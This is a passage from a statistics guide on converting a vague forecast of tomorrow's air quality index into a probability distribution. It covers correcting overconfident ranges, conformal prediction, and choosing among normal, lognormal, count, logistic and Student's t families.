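If the forecaster is available, the simplest remedy is to ask for the two bounds separately. "What value are you 90% sure the index will stay below?" makes the forecaster think about smoke and still air, and "What value are you 90% sure it will stay above?" about wind and rain. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that each question brings different evidence to mind, according to Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. Teigen and Jørgensen had different people give the two bounds, and the resulting ranges were wider than those from people who gave both. An analyst with two forecasters can do the same.

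In several interview protocols, forecasters give their bounds before their best guess, so that the guess won't pull the bounds towards it. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with questions about percentages. Half of the participants gave their best guess first and half gave it last. The order made no difference to how well their confidence matched their hit rates, so an interviewer doesn't need to start over if a forecaster has already said "around 30".

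A second remedy is to ask forecasters how many days in ten the outcome would fall within their range, though this rarely corrects the overconfidence completely. According to McKenzie and colleagues, people's estimates of their own hit rate typically fall between the confidence level they stated and their actual hit rate, so a forecaster who expects six hits in ten may get fewer.

Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a third method, called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. The forecaster sees the entire range of possible values cut into intervals and gives a probability for each. For tomorrow's index, the answers might be:

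| Index | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 3% |
| 10 to 20 | 12% |
| 20 to 30 | 35% |
| 30 to 40 | 30% |
| 40 to 50 | 12% |
| 50 to 100 | 7% |
| Above 100 | 1% |

This forecaster puts only 65% probability between 20 and 40. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the 80% range is about 16 to 48, extending further above 30 than below it. Haran found that this method reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. But economists in the Philadelphia survey, which uses much the same format, were still too confident, so this range may need correcting too.

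### Rescaling from a track record

A record of past forecasts allows a direct correction. Suppose, for this calculation, that the forecaster calls 20 to 40 a 90% range, and that only half of their past 90% ranges contained the truth. In practice, they have been giving 50% ranges. A normal distribution has 50% of its probability within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean and 90% within 1.645. The half-width therefore has to grow by a factor of

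1.645 / 0.674 = 2.44

which turns 10 into 24.4 and the range into 5.6 to 54.4.

That calculation adds and subtracts the same amount. For a quantity that can't be negative, it often makes more sense to multiply and divide by the same factor, which means doing the calculation on a logarithmic scale. The middle of the range is then 28.3, because 28.3/20 equals 40/28.3. Stretching by 2.44 on this scale gives 12.1 to 65.9.

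The two corrected ranges come from the same words and the same record, but they give different probabilities of a bad day. The plain version gives a 9% chance of an index above 50 and about a one-in-a-million chance of an index above 100, while the logarithmic version gives 13% and 0.7%. The plain version also puts about 2% of its probability below zero. Before the correction, the choice of scale made little difference between 20 and 40, but widening extends the range to values where the two distributions differ more.

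The next table applies the same method to the standard reading.

| Past 80% ranges that contained the truth | Factor | Corrected range, plain scale | Corrected range, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.90 | 11.0 to 49.0 | 14.6 to 54.6 |
| 60% | 1.52 | 14.8 to 45.2 | 16.7 to 47.9 |
| 70% | 1.24 | 17.6 to 42.4 | 18.4 to 43.4 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 22.2 to 37.8 | 21.6 to 37.1 |

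A short record gives only a rough estimate of the widening factor. If 10 of 20 ranges caught the truth, the true hit rate could easily be between 39% and 61%, so the right factor for an 80% range could be anywhere from 2.5 down to 1.5. The factors also assume that the forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors followed the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, 90% ranges that caught the truth half the time would have to be 6.3 times as wide.

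Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by using the past errors directly. In the version that Hobor and colleagues applied to language models, the analyst takes each past forecast, divides the distance between the best guess and the truth by the width of the stated range, and sorts the resulting ratios. With 19 past forecasts and a target of 80%, the analyst uses the 16th smallest ratio, because 0.8 × (19 + 1) = 16. If that ratio is 0.9, the new range for a forecast with a best guess of 30 and a stated range 20 points wide extends 0.9 × 20 = 18 points either side of 30, from 12 to 48.

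On average, ranges made this way contain the truth at least 80% of the time if the new question is of the same kind as the old ones. Hobor and colleagues' 95% ranges contained the answer close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, effort and subject, though they flagged any group with fewer than 15 past answers as too small. Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds a fixed amount to each end of the range, and their models' adjusted 99% ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time.

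The condition about similar questions is the hardest to meet. GPT-6 Astra's good record on economic experiments may not carry over to news questions, and a person's record on trivia may be a poor guide to their forecasts of air quality. A scoring rule should also account for width as well as hit rate, because a forecaster could reach 80% with four ranges of zero to a million and one of 3 to 4.

### When to leave the range alone

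The clearest case for not widening a forecaster's ranges is a good record on similar questions, which a forecaster who gets prompt results may have. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites evidence, some of it from weather forecasters, that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. Somebody who forecasts a city's air quality every day and sees the result the next morning has ideal conditions for learning how wide their ranges should be.

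The right correction also depends on the range's stated percentage. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. Applying a factor derived from 90% ranges to a 50% range could widen a range that is already too wide.

An analyst should also avoid correcting a range twice. Some forecasters know that people's ranges tend to be too narrow and have already widened theirs, so the analyst should ask. A margin calculated from a statistical model's past errors already includes the correction. If a forecaster widened "plus or minus 10" after a second round of questions, a widening factor based on their first answers no longer applies.

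Often the analyst has no record of past forecasts and nobody to ask. Assuming a hit rate of 60 to 70% then seems reasonable, which widens the range by between a quarter and a half, to roughly 15 to 45 at most. The laboratory hit rates for single 80% ranges would imply more than doubling the width, but they come mostly from questions about unfamiliar facts, and tomorrow's air quality is a familiar quantity forecast a day ahead. The assumed hit rate is a judgement, and the analyst should record it beside the original range. The standard reading takes 20 to 40 as the range after any such correction.

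## Choosing the family from limits, scale and cause

Once 20 and 40 are settled as the 10th and 90th percentiles, the analyst has to choose a family. Five questions about the quantity usually narrow the choice to one or two. *Choosing an appropriate distribution*, a manual page for the decision-modeling software Analytica, has a similar list. It recommends quickly choosing a simple standard family for most quantities and saving the detailed work for the few that turn out to matter to the result.

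### Can it go below zero, or above a ceiling?

A normal distribution has no limits, so it puts some probability on impossible values when the quantity being forecast has a limit. Under the standard reading, zero is 3.8 standard deviations below 30, and the normal curve puts only 0.006% of its probability below zero. For a forecast of "around 10, plus or minus 10", it would put 10% below zero. As a rough rule, a limit three or more standard deviations away can be ignored, because the normal puts about 0.1% or less beyond it. This is why people can use normal distributions for adult heights, even though heights can't be negative.

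If the floor is close and there is no ceiling, the usual choices are the lognormal and the gamma, both right-skewed families that start at zero. If there is also a ceiling, as with a percentage, the usual choice is the beta. Many quantities have a practical limit that nobody can place exactly. In Analytica's example, no human could weigh 5,000 pounds, but it is less clear that 500 is impossible. For such quantities, it is safer to choose a family whose tail falls gradually toward zero than to invent a ceiling.

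### Is it a count?

The air quality index comes in whole numbers but isn't a count. A question in the Berkeley course text does ask for a count, the number of headlines or opening lines in the New York Times technology section that would include "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" in a particular week. Suppose the forecaster had answered that question with "around 30, plus or minus 10".

The text divides the week into 168 hours, each with some small chance p of such an article, so the expected number is λ = 168p. For an expected 30 articles, the chance is about 18% in each hour, or 0.3% in each minute. As the intervals get shorter and λ stays the same, the distribution of the total approaches the Poisson:

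P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The Poisson has one parameter, its mean, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) always equals that mean. A mean of 30 fixes the standard deviation at √30, or about 5.5. The 80% range is then 23 to 37, and about 95% of the probability lies from 20 to 40. Under the standard reading, the forecaster's margin is too wide for a Poisson with that mean.

The forecaster may still be right, because a Poisson assumes that they know the rate exactly. The negative binomial distribution lets the rate vary as well. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean and a smaller r means a less certain rate. The standard reading needs a variance of 7.8², or 60.9, so

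30 + 900/r = 60.9, which gives r ≈ 29.

This distribution has its 10th and 90th percentiles at 20 and 40, as required. It gives a 1% chance of more than 50 articles, compared with 0.03% for the Poisson.

A rule in the measurement committee JCGM's 2008 supplement to its uncertainty guide shows how much knowledge an r of 29 represents. If someone has counted q objects in one sample and knows nothing else, the supplement assigns the underlying average a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both q + 1. After a single week with 30 articles, the distribution of the average therefore has a mean and variance of 31. Next week's count adds a Poisson variance of another 31, which makes the total variance 62 and the standard deviation 7.9, almost the same as under the standard reading. So "plus or minus 10" is about right for someone who has seen one week of data. After ten weeks with 300 articles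 in total, the standard deviation for the next week's count should be about 5.8.

For large counts, a Poisson is nearly always too narrow. If a website expects 3,000 visitors, the Poisson's 80% range is roughly 2,930 to 3,070, and hardly anyone knows a rate that well. Events that come in clusters, such as guests who arrive as families, also make the count more variable than a Poisson. A fixed number of chances makes the count less variable. If 40 people are invited and each has an independent 75% chance of coming, the count is binomial, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of only 2.7. Large counts are often easier to treat as continuous.

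### Do the uncertainties add or multiply?

"Give or take 10" and "within a factor of two" describe different kinds of uncertainty. For an estimate of 30, the first gives a range of 20 to 40 and the second a range of 15 to 60. To tell which applies, the analyst can ask whether the margin would grow if the estimate were ten times as large. In the Berkeley course text's example, a 20-person company might lay off one person in a bad year, but a 10,000-person company would have to lay off hundreds for the same relative effect. Changes in company size are therefore better treated as multiplying than as adding.

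The central limit theorem links addition to the normal distribution. Suppose ten independent influences on tomorrow's index each raise or lower it by 2.5 points, starting from 30. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations, only one reaches 55, because all ten influences must raise the index, while 252 leave it at 30. In 912 of them, or 89%, the index ends between 20 and 40. The result is already close to a bell curve, although each influence has just two possible values. The original distributions matter little. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose six outcomes are equally likely, although the average of ten rolls follows a bell curve centred on 3.5.

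If each influence instead multiplies or divides the index by 1.09, the extremes are no longer the same distance from 30. The index reaches 71 if all ten push upwards, a rise of 41 points, and falls to 12.7 if all ten push downwards, a drop of only 17. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the central limit theorem applies to the logarithm of the index, which tends towards a normal distribution. By definition, the index itself then tends towards a lognormal distribution.

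Pollution has a cause of this second kind. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas, lists pollutant concentrations as lognormal because they result from successive dilutions, each of which leaves a fraction of what was there before. The index rises with concentration, but not proportionally, so the argument applies to it only roughly.

According to the notes in *Central Limit Theorem(s)*, the theorem requires that no single term be so large that it dominates the rest, and that the terms not be too strongly correlated. Lyon's *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* shows how easily everyday examples break the first condition. A 1,000-gram loaf is about 625 grams of flour and 375 of water. If a baker judges the flour by eye but weighs everything else precisely, the flour error is much larger than all the others. The loaf weights then follow whatever distribution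 the flour errors have, which may not be the normal distribution that textbooks attribute to many small errors adding up. Wildfire smoke can likewise outweigh all the other influences on air quality.

Shared causes violate the second condition. If a single weather system drives several influences, they tend to move together. In the example with ten influences of 2.5 points, the standard deviation is 7.9 if they are independent and 18.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Adding more small influences doesn't fix this, because the shared part never cancels out.

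Even when its conditions hold, the theorem approximates the far tails poorly. The ten additive influences can never take the index above 55, but a normal distribution gives every higher value some probability. Mouri's *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* makes the same point about the tails. It also proves that, for many positive, right-skewed quantities, the sum becomes approximately lognormal before it becomes approximately normal. For example, the sum of ten exponential variables has a skewness of 0.63, where zero means symmetric. The logarithm of that sum has a skewness of about −0.32, so it is only about half as lopsided.

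A quantity can have a roughly lognormal shape even when its causes add rather than multiply. A day's average pollution, for example, is based on a sum of hourly readings that can't be negative and are often skewed. Readings from neighbouring hours are similar, so the 24 readings are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and their average may well stay closer to a lognormal than to a normal.

The Berkeley text describes a third mechanism, in which large things grow because they are large. People move to big cities partly because the cities are big, and Twitter accounts with many followers attract more, but tomorrow's air has no such feedback. The feedback produces a power law, whose density falls as a power of the value and whose tail is even heavier than a lognormal's. According to the text, the two distributions often differ only far out in the tail.

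### Is the range lopsided?

The position of the best guess within the range also helps in choosing the family. In the air quality forecast, the ordinary midpoint of 20 and 40 is 30, which fits a normal distribution. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 28.3, which fits a lognormal. Someone whose median was 28 would also say "around 30", so this forecast is consistent with both. The two are easier to distinguish when the range is wider. For "around 30, somewhere between 10 and 90", the ordinary midpoint is 50 and the logarithmic one is 30, so the lognormal is clearly better.

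A best guess below even the logarithmic midpoint suggests a distribution more skewed than a lognormal, or a rare bad outcome that needs to be modeled separately. A longer left side often comes from a nearby ceiling. For example, attendance forecast at 95% could fall to 80% but can't rise above 100%, and a beta distribution can represent that limit.

The range of possible costs often has a longer right side. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, part of a cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives a drone's software a most likely cost of $35.5 million, with a minimum $3.2 million lower and a maximum $17 million higher. According to Analytica, environmental quantities are often skewed the same way because most cannot be negative.

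### Could there be two separate outcomes?

Combining groups can change which family fits. The heights of men and of women are each close to normal, but the averages are about 13 cm apart, and the Berkeley text shows that one normal curve fits the combined group badly. In a more extreme example from Analytica, the ages of people at a daycare centre at leaving time have one peak at 3 and another at 27.

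Analytica recommends describing each group with its own single-peaked distribution and then combining the distributions. For a forecast, the groups are possible situations. A forecaster who expects either a windy day or a still one has two distributions in mind, as does one who allows for smoke. The analyst should then return to the first question for each situation, because the answers may differ. On a clear day the index results from many modest influences, while on a smoky day it depends mostly on one fire.

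### Maximum entropy

All of this assumes that the analyst knows something about causes. The principle of maximum entropy is a rival method for someone who knows only a few facts about the quantity. Out of all the distributions that match those facts, it selects the one with the largest entropy:

S = −∫ g(x) ln g(x) dx

Here g is the density. Entropy is larger for more spread-out distributions, so the selected distribution adds the least information beyond the facts it must match. JCGM's supplement applies the principle to quantities that nobody has measured repeatedly, and ISO/IEC (2021), an international guide to building measurement models, still refers readers to the supplement for choosing distributions.

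The table applies four of the supplement's assignments to the air quality forecast. The second assignment treats the 10 in "plus or minus 10" as rounded, with the true margin between 5 and 15.

| What the analyst knows | Assigned distribution | For the air quality forecast | Chance above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper limits only | Flat | All values from 20 to 40 equally likely | zero |
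| Limits, stated inexactly | Flat top with curved sides | 5% above 40, nothing above 45 | zero |
| Best estimate and standard uncertainty | Normal | Mean 30, standard deviation 7.8 | 0.5% |
| Best estimate of a non-negative quantity, nothing else | Exponential | Mean 30, density highest at zero | 19% |

The other entries in JCGM's table cover more specialised cases. For example, the sum of two quantities with flat distributions of equal width gets a triangular distribution, and a quantity that cycles regularly between two limits gets a U-shaped one. A few repeated readings of a normal quantity give a t distribution, derived using Bayes' theorem instead of maximum entropy.

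The four rows show how much the distribution depends on which facts the analyst includes. The exponential uses only the floor and the average, so it puts 49% of its probability below 20, more than someone who said "around 30, plus or minus 10" would accept.

The normal in the third row assumes that no limits are known, but the index cannot fall below zero. Olivares and Paris (2012), in *About the probability distribution of a quantity with given mean and variance*, show that when the analyst also knows the limits, the maximum entropy distribution follows a curve of the form exp(−a − bx − cx²), cut off at those limits. It is close to a normal only when the standard deviation is small compared with the distance between the limits. The floor makes practically no difference to the air quality forecast, but for a quantity with the same floor and a standard deviation nearly as large as its mean,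 the curve comes close to the exponential.

A stricter test is to apply the principle to exactly what the standard reading contains: a 10% chance below 20, 80% between 20 and 40, and 10% above 40. The result spreads the probability evenly within each range. If the index stops at 500, the nominal top of the scale, the 10% above 40 is spread over 460 points, so the chance of an index above 100 is 8.7% and a value of 300 is as likely as 45. The forecaster didn't rule this out, but anyone with a basic knowledge of air quality would.

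*A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability* rejects maximum entropy for continuous quantities because "what is uniform in x is not uniform in x²". A distribution that is flat in the index from 20 to 40 puts 50% of its probability below 30, while one that is flat in the logarithm of the index puts 58% there and one that is flat in its square puts 42%. Given a mean and standard deviation, maximum entropy produces a normal distribution if they describe the index and a lognormal if they describe its logarithm. An analyst who uses maximum entropy therefore has to decide first whether to treat the quantity as additive or multiplicative.

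The two principles agree when influences add. Lyon explains that adding independent influences while holding the variance fixed increases the entropy, which is highest for the normal distribution. The principles lead to different choices for the air quality forecast. Maximum entropy on the plain scale gives a normal, with a 0.5% chance of an index above 50, while dilution suggests a lognormal, with a 1.8% chance. The lognormal is the better choice here because it uses knowledge about pollution that the other calculation leaves out, though neither principle allows for the smoke. Maximum entropy is more useful when there is no such knowledge, and it mostly confirms the usual default of a normal curve.

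### Advice from GAO and Analytica

*Common Probability Distributions*, an appendix to GAO's cost guide, lists the triangular, lognormal, beta, uniform (flat) and normal as the five families that cost estimators use most. GAO considers them generally sufficient, given the quality of interview data. It finds the normal less useful for risks, which are usually lopsided, and notes that interviewees usually can't supply the beta's shape parameters. Its analysts typically use triangular distributions because people easily understand a lowest, most likely and highest value.

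Analytica's *Parametric continuous distributions* recommends a triangular distribution only when the analyst knows the limits and the most likely value but little else. It gives even less support to the flat distribution, since people usually know that some part of the range is more likely than the rest. If the analyst has low, middle and high estimates and no reason to prefer a particular shape, it recommends a smooth distribution fitted to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and any limit, such as zero. The standard reading provides almost exactly this information.

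GAO acknowledges that the triangular distribution's absolute end points are a drawback, but says they cause no trouble in practice because the distribution feeds into a simulation. That is reasonable for a programme with many cost elements. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* multiplies costs by uncertain factors: 97% to 105% for labour productivity, 97% to 106% for estimating errors and 76% to 140% for software size. If all three applied to one element, its cost could rise by 56% or fall by 28%, so the total can go well beyond any single factor's limits. A forecast of tomorrow's air quality index involves only one number, so if its triangular distribution ends at 40, nothing else in the calculation can take the index any higher. Analytica's advice therefore suits this forecast better.

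JCGM asks scientists to record the reason for the distribution they choose. For the air quality forecast, a short record could list these reasons: the value has a floor at zero but no nearby ceiling, it isn't a count, the influences on it mostly multiply, past values are skewed to the right, and smoke is a possible separate outcome. This points to a lognormal distribution for an ordinary day, with a normal as a close second. The table gives the choices for other quantities.

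| Features of the quantity | Family | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate influences that add, no limit nearby | Normal; logistic or Student's t if large surprises are plausible | Tomorrow's temperature |
| Can't be negative, no ceiling, uncertainty works like a factor | Lognormal, or gamma | Pollutant concentration |
| Floor and ceiling, with one peak | Beta | Percentage of voters who turn out |
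| Firm limits and a most likely value, little else | Triangular | Cost of a component |
| Firm limits only | Flat | Position of a stopped wheel |
| Can't be negative, only the average known | Exponential | Wait for the next random event |
| Count of independent events at a known rate | Poisson | Thunderstorms in a season |
| Count with an uncertain rate, or events in clusters | Negative binomial | Articles on a topic next week |
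| Count out of a fixed number of independent chances | Binomial | Invited guests who come |
| Large things grow because they are large | Power law | City populations |
| Two or more distinct situations | A separate family for each, combined | Air quality with or without smoke |

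## Normal, logistic and Student's t distributions for symmetric estimates

The normal distribution was a close second choice for air quality on an ordinary day and the first choice for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. The logistic and Student's t distributions are also symmetric but give more probability to large forecast errors.

### The normal distribution

The normal density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

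where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Each percentile lies a fixed number of standard deviations, z, from the mean. For the 10th percentile z is −1.282, for the 25th −0.674, for the median 0 and for the 90th 1.282. If a forecaster states any two percentiles, x₁ and x₂, then

σ = (x₂ − x₁) / (z₂ − z₁) and μ = x₁ − z₁σ

Under the standard reading, σ = (40 − 20)/2.563 = 7.8, and μ = 20 + 1.282 × 7.8 = 30. The two percentiles don't have to be equally far from the median. If a forecaster sees a one-in-four chance of an index below 25 and a one-in-ten chance of an index above 40, then σ = 15/1.956 = 7.7 and μ = 30.2.

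Anyone who chooses this curve assumes two things the forecaster never said. The first is that equal misses in either direction are equally likely, so 15 has the same chance as 45. The second is that large misses practically never happen. Because the formula squares the distance from the mean, the density falls by a larger factor with each further 10 points: 2.3 between 30 and 40, 12 between 40 and 50, 61 between 50 and 60, and 314 between 60 and 70. The chance of an index above 70 is about one in seven million, so someone who made this forecast every day would expect to wait more than 18,000 years to see one. That chance is too low for any city that ever gets smoke.

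### When the curve runs below zero

Under the standard reading of "plus or minus 10", the chance of an index below zero is small enough to ignore. If the phrase means a 50% range instead, σ is 14.8 and the normal curve puts that chance at 2.2%, which is too large to ignore.

The usual repair is truncation. The analyst deletes the part of the curve below zero and divides the rest by 0.978, the probability that remains, so that the total is 1 again. The mean of what is left is

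μ + σ × φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here the mean moves from 30 to 30.8, the median to 30.4, and the standard deviation shrinks from 14.8 to 14.0. These are small changes to a rough forecast.

For "around 10, plus or minus 10", with 0 and 20 as the 10th and 90th percentiles, truncating at zero distorts the estimate more. It removes 10% of the probability and moves the mean to 11.5 and the 10th percentile from 0 to 3.1, so the result no longer matches what the forecaster said. The shape is also odd, because the density drops from 44% of its peak to nothing at zero. The analyst could search for a new μ and σ that restore the stated percentiles after truncation, but the abrupt drop would remain, so a family that starts at zero is a better choice.

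Reifschneider and Tulip (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2017) consider truncation for the US Federal Reserve's interest rate forecasts. The Fed shows its uncertainty as a shaded band around the forecast, and the band can run below zero when rates are low. If the Fed cuts the band off at zero, readers may conclude that it regards negative rates as unrealistic or undesirable, but if it doesn't, they may conclude that it is prepared to impose them.

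The Fed held its interest rate near zero for years, until December 2015, so a forecaster of interest rates should arguably move the probability of impossible values below zero onto zero. Truncation instead spreads that probability over the rest of the curve. Moving it onto zero in the 50% reading of the air quality forecast would leave the mean at 30.1. But an air quality index of exactly zero hardly ever happens, so truncation suits air quality better.

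### The logistic distribution

The logistic distribution looks much like the normal but has heavier tails. Its cumulative probability has a simple formula:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

The scale, s, controls the width. Solving for x gives the value at any cumulative probability p:

x = μ + s × ln(p / (1 − p))

At the 90th percentile, p/(1 − p) is 9, so 40 = 30 + s × ln 9, and s = 10/2.197 = 4.55. The standard deviation is πs/√3, or 8.3.

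Under the logistic, the odds against an index above 40 are 9 to 1, and every further 10 points multiplies them by 9, to 81 to 1 at 50 and 729 to 1 at 60. The logistic's tail shrinks by a steady factor, while the normal's shrinks by a growing one, and both shrink much faster than a power law's. This is why PreliZ's *Logistic Distribution*, a manual page for a statistics library, can suggest the logistic as a replacement for the normal "when heavier tails are needed" and still label it light-tailed.

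Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has forecasters enter their forecasts as logistic curves. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, a forecaster sets the peak and shape of a curve with sliders, and can combine up to five curves with different weights. Combining curves lets a forecaster represent separate scenarios, such as a windy day and a still one, or a small chance of smoke.

Metaculus originally used normal curves. Its undated announcement, *Numerical question updates*, gives two reasons for switching to logistic ones. First, the logistic has "slightly less punishing tail behavior", which matters because forecasters lose points when the true value lands where they put little probability. Second, a logistic tail is close to an exponential curve, which Metaculus considered a good shape for forecasts centred outside the range that a question covers. For example, one question about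 supersonic transport had a range ending in 2030, so a forecaster who expected a much later date would have only the lower tail of their curve inside it.

Forecasters who submit by computer program aren't restricted by the sliders. They send 201 cumulative probabilities, which can trace almost any shape, but Metaculus requires each to exceed the one before by at least 0.00005. On a question about an index from 0 to 500 in equal steps, 160 of the 200 steps lie above 100, so every forecaster would have to put at least 0.8% there. The normal distribution under the standard reading puts almost no probability there.

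### Student's t, for an uncertain standard deviation

The recipe for the normal gives a σ of 7.8, which assumes the forecaster knows the spread exactly, and few people do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the standard deviation is 5 if the weather stays settled and 11 if it doesn't, and gives each an even chance. Averaging the two normal curves gives an 80% range of 19.9 to 40.1, almost exactly the standard reading. But the settled case raises the density at 30 from 0.051 to 0.058, and the unsettled case makes the tails heavier. The chance of an index above 50 is 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the single normal.

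Student's t distribution does the same with a continuous spread of possible standard deviations. If the quantity is normal for any given σ, and 1/σ² follows a gamma distribution, averaging over σ gives a t. Its density is proportional to

(1 + (x − μ)² / (νs²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

where s is the scale and ν, the degrees of freedom, reflects how well the forecaster knows the spread. At ν = 1 the formula gives the Cauchy distribution, and as ν grows it approaches the normal. Someone who estimates the spread from n past readings gets n − 1 degrees of freedom, so ν = 3 corresponds to just four readings.

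The 90th percentile of a t with 3 degrees of freedom lies 1.638 scale units above the centre, so the standard reading gives s = 10/1.638 = 6.11. This curve corresponds to a forecaster who is very unsure of σ, with a median of 6.9 and an 80% range of 4.2 to 13.8, roughly a factor of two either way. Far from the centre, the chance of a miss beyond a given distance falls by a factor of about eight when that distance doubles.

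Farmer and Lafond tested this reasoning against real errors in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Their model forecasts technology costs and estimates how erratic each one is from a short stretch of its own history, so in theory its errors, divided by the estimated spread, should follow a t distribution. The t fit the errors well over a wide range of horizons.

The table shows a normal, a logistic and two Student's t distributions, all fitted so that 20 and 40 are the 10th and 90th percentiles.

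| Distribution | Scale | Standard deviation | Chance of 25 to 35 | Chance below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.80 | 7.8 | 48% | 0.006% |
| Logistic | 4.55 | 8.3 | 50% | 0.14% |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 6.78 | 8.7 | 51% | 0.3% |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 6.11 | 10.6 | 53% | 0.8% |

The curves are so similar in the middle that a forecaster could hardly choose between them by eye. The scales aren't comparable across rows, because each formula uses its scale differently. The last column shows that, because the distributions are symmetric, any increase in the chance of a very bad day adds equally to the chance of an impossible value. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom may need truncating even under the standard reading.

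### How real forecast errors are distributed

Some errors do follow a normal distribution. In the Berkeley course text *Common Probability Distributions*, Steinhardt describes a model he fitted as an undergraduate to predict the pitch, roll and other movements of an autonomous aeroplane. The model's errors all closely followed normal curves. His explanation is that a good engineer would have found and removed any source of error that dominated the others. Nobody can remove a dominant source of error from the weather or the economy.

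Economists' forecasts have some of the longest records. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters up to 1997, using forecasters with at least 30 forecasts of the same kind. They measured the tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the errors averaged about 6.5 or more for inflation and GDP growth, and about 4.5 for unemployment and the interest rate on Treasury bills. It was clearly above 3 for all but the longer-range interest rate forecasts.

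For a t distribution with more than 4 degrees of freedom, kurtosis and ν are linked by

kurtosis = 3(ν − 2) / (ν − 4)

so 6.5 corresponds to a ν of 5.7 and 4.5 to a ν of 8. The logistic's kurtosis is 4.2, which makes it a fair match for the second group. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) uses the same link to widen prediction ranges whose errors have heavy tails. The method has a blind spot, though. The kurtosis of a t with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom is infinite, and no sample can show that, so the formula can never return ν = 3 however heavy the true tails are.

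Averaging the forecasts didn't remove the heavy tails. The errors of the survey's mean forecast had kurtosis between 4 and 8, with the same exceptions.

Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, objects that tests like Harvey and Newbold's treat successive errors as independent, even though a forecaster who is too optimistic this quarter tends to be too optimistic the next. He designed tests that allow for this and applied them to average forecasts for the G7 countries, one to six quarters ahead, from 1994 to 2015. At the 10% significance level, the tests rejected a normal distribution for 52% of the GDP series and 26% of the inflation series. They rejected symmetry for only 5% and 10%, about what chance would produce. Vávra attributes the departures from normality mainly to heavy tails and suggests that central banks use the t distribution for their uncertainty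 bands.

The series that passed the normality test are weak evidence for the normal distribution. In Vávra's simulations with 100 observations, the test detected shocks with a kurtosis of 11.6 only 28 to 38% of the time, and his real series had 84 observations each. The evidence for symmetry may be weak for the same reason, and Harvey and Newbold did find skewed errors for inflation and unemployment. But they averaged over forecasters, who tend to make the same mistakes. In the Reserve Bank of Australia paper, different forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, so thirty forecasters missing in the same direction may be little more evidence of skew than one.

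Reifschneider and Tulip are more comfortable with the normal. They count how often outcomes fell within one typical past error of the forecast, which should happen 68% of the time under a normal distribution. For the forecasts that Federal Reserve policymakers had published since late 2007, the shares were 72% for GDP growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. They judge that these shares are not significantly different from 70%, given how few independent observations there are. But heavy-tailed distributions also have shares above 68%, because rare large errors inflate the standard deviation, so more outcomes fall within it. The share is 72% for the logistic, 75% for a t with 5 degrees of freedom and 82% for a t with 3. The observed shares fit these distributions at least as well as they fit the normal.

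Heavy tails also occur outside economics. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, found widespread departures from normality in the errors of a consumer goods company's sales forecasts for 153 products. They chose a distribution for each product and recalculated how much spare stock to hold. In a simulation, this and several other changes to the calculation reduced average inventory by 9.9% with no significant drop in the share of demand the company could meet. They left out 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the data, which is reasonable for planning ordinary stock but removes the kind of year that tails are meant to cover.

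Past errors are sometimes a poor guide to future uncertainty. According to the newsletter *Knightian uncertainty dispatch*, the European Central Bank replaced the uncertainty bands in its projections with three scenarios in March 2026 because its staff thought bands based on past errors would be unreliable in the circumstances.

None of these records covers one-day forecasts of air quality. In *TailedTS*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) include air quality indices among datasets they describe as often skewed and heavy-tailed, but those are readings, not forecast errors. If the analyst wants a symmetric curve for the air quality forecast, a t distribution with about 5 degrees of freedom has the most support, though that support comes from economics. It gives a 1.6% chance of an index above 50, three times the chance under a normal distribution.

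## Lognormal distributions for positive, lopsided estimates

A t distribution with tails heavy enough for very bad days also puts some probability below zero, even though the air quality index cannot be negative. The lognormal distribution covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right than on the left.

### Fitting a lognormal to 20 and 40

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which tends to happen when many influences multiply. Its density is

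p(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x, not of x itself. To fit one, the analyst takes the logarithms of two percentiles and applies the recipe for the normal. Under the standard reading,

σ = ln(40/20) / 2.563 = 0.270 and μ = ln √(20 × 40) = 3.342

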